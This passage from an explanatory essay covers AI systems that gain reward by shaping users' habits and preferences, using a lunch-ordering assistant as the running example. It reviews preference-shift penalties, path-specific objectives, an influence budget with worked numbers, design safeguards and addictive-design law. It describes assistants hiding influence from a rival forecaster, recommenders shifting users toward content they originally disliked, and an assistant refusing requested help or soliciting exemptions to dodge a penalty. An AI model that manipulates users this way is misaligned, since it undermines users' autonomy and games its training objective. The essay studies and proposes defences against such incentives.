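| Reminder that only the assistant knows about | 95% | 60% | 95% | 0.1225 |

Competition removes the reward for steering only if the rival has information about the assistant's actions. Otherwise, the assistant gains from any influence it can hide from the rival. A habit would be harder to hide than a reminder because it forms over weeks, and if the rival kept learning from the user's orders, its forecasts would soon reflect the change. The developer would have to keep the rival up to date, since an old model would go on forecasting 60 percent and the assistant would receive a reward of 0.1225 every day.

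Another gap Hudson points out is that forecasters who predict only how much someone will enjoy each restaurant can still influence which dish the person orders. Forecasts for each dish would reduce this influence but multiply the options. Hudson shows that forecasters still have an incentive to be honest when each comparison discards half the options, a method that would take about ten comparisons to choose among 1,000 dishes.

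### Penalizing changes in what people want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, leave the reward for engagement in place and add a counterweight. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model of users on records of what a recommender showed them and what they chose.
2. Use the model to simulate how people's preferences would change under a new recommender.
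3. Simulate the same people with random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.
4. Train the new recommender to choose items that would appeal to three versions of each person: as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations.

Stuart Russell is one of the paper's co-authors, and the test was built around the worry in *Human Compatible*. The simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, and a recommender could get more engagement from people who chose less randomly. It therefore had a reason to move users towards those preferences. The table shows how well each recommender's choices suited the three versions of the user, with higher numbers better:

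| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users until they watched things their original selves would have disliked. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The penalized recommender's high total is expected, because it was trained on the sum of all three columns. The penalty also worked when the recommender had trained only on users simulated from past records, which is more informative because a real developer would have to train it that way.

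All of these users were artificial. Carroll and colleagues also had to assume a rule for how people's choices follow from their preferences, though the researchers' estimates remained fairly accurate when that rule was somewhat wrong.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's path-specific objectives stop a system from gaining reward by changing a chosen part of the world, but don't penalize the change itself. The developer first picks out a *delicate* part of the world, one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The developer then estimates how that part would develop if the system followed some harmless default, and calculates the reward as if it had developed that way.

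In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

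For the lunch assistant, the delicate part would be the user's habit strength. Suppose a noon habit would raise the accuracy of its forecasts from 60 to 80 percent. Training would score the assistant as if the habit had never formed, giving it 60. The assistant would still get full credit for reading the user's calendar, and if the user formed the habit independently, it could use the habit in its forecasts.

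Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried three ways of estimating the default in Krueger and colleagues' recommender. All three slowed the change in users' interests with little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. But interests drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. They therefore warn that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it.

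Habit strength doesn't look stable in this sense, because it grows with any repetition in a steady context. The assistant would also still be rewarded for the 11:55 reminder, since the reminder works without a habit. To remove that reward as well, the developer would have to score each forecast against what the user would have done without being prompted.

### A penalty on habit strength

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose an influence budget. It limits how far a system may move people's preferences, in total and at each step, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention. They haven't tested the idea, but a developer could adapt it to habits by comparing the assistant's users with a randomly chosen unexposed group:

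$$\text{penalized loss} = \text{average log loss} + \lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\ H_{\text{exposed}} - H_{\text{unexposed}}\big)$$

H is each group's average habit strength for one action in one context, and λ sets the price of increasing it.

The reminder that raises ordering from 60 to 95 percent of days lowers log loss by 0.474. By Klein's formula with the toothbrushing values, it also raises habit strength (H) from 0.55 to 0.66. A penalty of λ times H outweighs the reduction in log loss once λ exceeds about 4.3 (0.474 / 0.11). The developer should measure H with questionnaires and changes of context, because Klein's formula would also assign a stronger habit to a user who ordered more often after careful thought.

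A penalty for a slow-growing habit would affect a myopic learner no more than the habit's delayed benefit to accuracy does, so the developer would have to apply the penalty when choosing between versions that had each kept their users for months. Penalizing the average change in habit strength could also miss harm. If reminders raised habit strength by 0.5 in a tenth of users while standing orders lowered it by 0.5 in another tenth, the average wouldn't change. Penalizing the change in each user separately would avoid this, but nobody can observe how strong a particular user's habit would have been without the assistant.

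The penalty discourages the assistant from helping people who ask for help building a habit. Suppose 200 people want to get used to running after breakfast, and the developer gives a random half of them the assistant. After three months, average habit strength is 0.50 among those with the assistant and 0.15 among the rest. With λ at 4.3, the penalty is 4.3 × 0.35 = 1.5. Making a 50/50 user perfectly predictable would reduce the assistant's prediction loss by at most 0.69, so no gain in accuracy could offset the penalty for doing what these people asked.

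The assistant could avoid the penalty by refusing to help. It could also send reminders indefinitely, since reminders can keep a behavior regular while hindering habit formation. The runners would then stop running when the reminders stopped, which is the opposite of what they wanted.

One fix is to let users set a target for a habit they request. The penalty for that habit would then start only above the target or the unexposed group's level, whichever is higher. With a target of 0.6, the running habit would incur no penalty. The exemption would have to cover only the requested habit, so that the assistant would still be penalized for building others, such as opening the app at breakfast. Kanwal and Tran suggest changing the baseline instead. They note that when a system is meant to teach, a human tutor may be a better comparison than no help. The runners could be compared with people who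 had a human coach.

An exemption for requested habits gives the assistant a reason to solicit requests. It could get the noodle habit exempted just by asking, "Shall I help you make this a routine?" The developer could count only requests that the user makes unprompted, but would still have to decide how long a request remains valid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant would make him miserable by serving his original wish, but if it instead served whatever he wanted at the end, it would have a reason to change what he wants.

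Neither the first request nor the final verdict is a safe guide by itself. The runners could renew their request every month, where the assistant can't argue for renewal, and cancel it at any time. The assistant might still influence them, but a runner who had a knee injury in June would not be held to a request made in January.

### Changing the product

A developer can also make habits less likely to form without changing how the model is trained. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists safeguards against over-reliance, including interfaces that discourage hasty reactions, such as approving a default without review, and systems that don't penalize users for rejecting or ignoring suggestions. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes preventing unhealthy dependency among its principles. These are recommendations, and the best evidence on how such changes might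 work comes from experiments run for other purposes.

A prompt to reflect would replace the pre-filled order with a question, such as "What do you feel like today?" Having to decide each day should weaken the user's habit of tapping through the menu. The prompt would lower the accuracy score if the user went back to ordering on 60 percent of days. People may also learn to dismiss the question without reading it, making the prompt part of the routine.

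Showing fewer suggestions can reduce their influence, as it did in Arnold and colleagues' captioning experiment. Varying when they appear might also work, since habits form more readily in a stable context. But varied timing would be wrong for the runners, who want a stable cue.

Goals that users set for themselves have the strongest support, because Allcott and colleagues' participants used their phones less when they could set their own time limits. A time limit can reduce engagement but does little about predictability. Someone who opens the lunch app for one minute at noon every day would never reach the limit. Trying two new restaurants a month, or allowing only three suggestions a week, might be a more suitable goal for that person.

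Withdrawing help suits habits that people want. The assistant could phase out the runners' reminders, as Zhang and colleagues did with toothbrushing. If someone stopped running, it could resume the reminders for a while and then try again. Denton and colleagues describe a similar pattern in education, where AI seems to support long-term learning when its help is carefully designed and structured, but can harm learning otherwise.

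So that the accuracy score doesn't discourage the assistant from withdrawing reminders, a developer could exclude days without reminders from the score, or reward the assistant for how well people keep going without its help. That reward would again favour building habits, so it should apply only to habits the user has requested.

### What the law covers

The main European and American laws on addictive design don't regulate predictive accuracy as an objective. Some could still apply to a system trained for accuracy, because they concern its effects or features rather than its purpose.

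Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is intended or only an effect, so a company couldn't defend itself by saying it only wanted better forecasts. But the ban probably doesn't cover a visible reminder to order noodles, which is hardly deceptive and does little harm.

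The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate people or impair their ability to choose freely. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act with features including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The Act also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, which might reveal an accuracy objective. These duties apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so a private assistant may not be covered.

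New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Both define these feeds largely by their use of information about the user to choose what to show, regardless of the algorithm's objective. A feed trained only to predict clicks would therefore be covered. The definitions concern media that users create or share, so they would not cover a lunch assistant.

Both states have since regulated companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion chatbot to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft of SB 243 that would have restricted unpredictable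 rewards.

Reminders every three hours address long conversations but would miss a habit of using an assistant for one minute at the same time each day. A law aimed at optimization for predictive accuracy would need a different test. It could require companies that train on live users, or sell forecasts about them, to keep an unexposed comparison group and report how much more predictable their other users have become.
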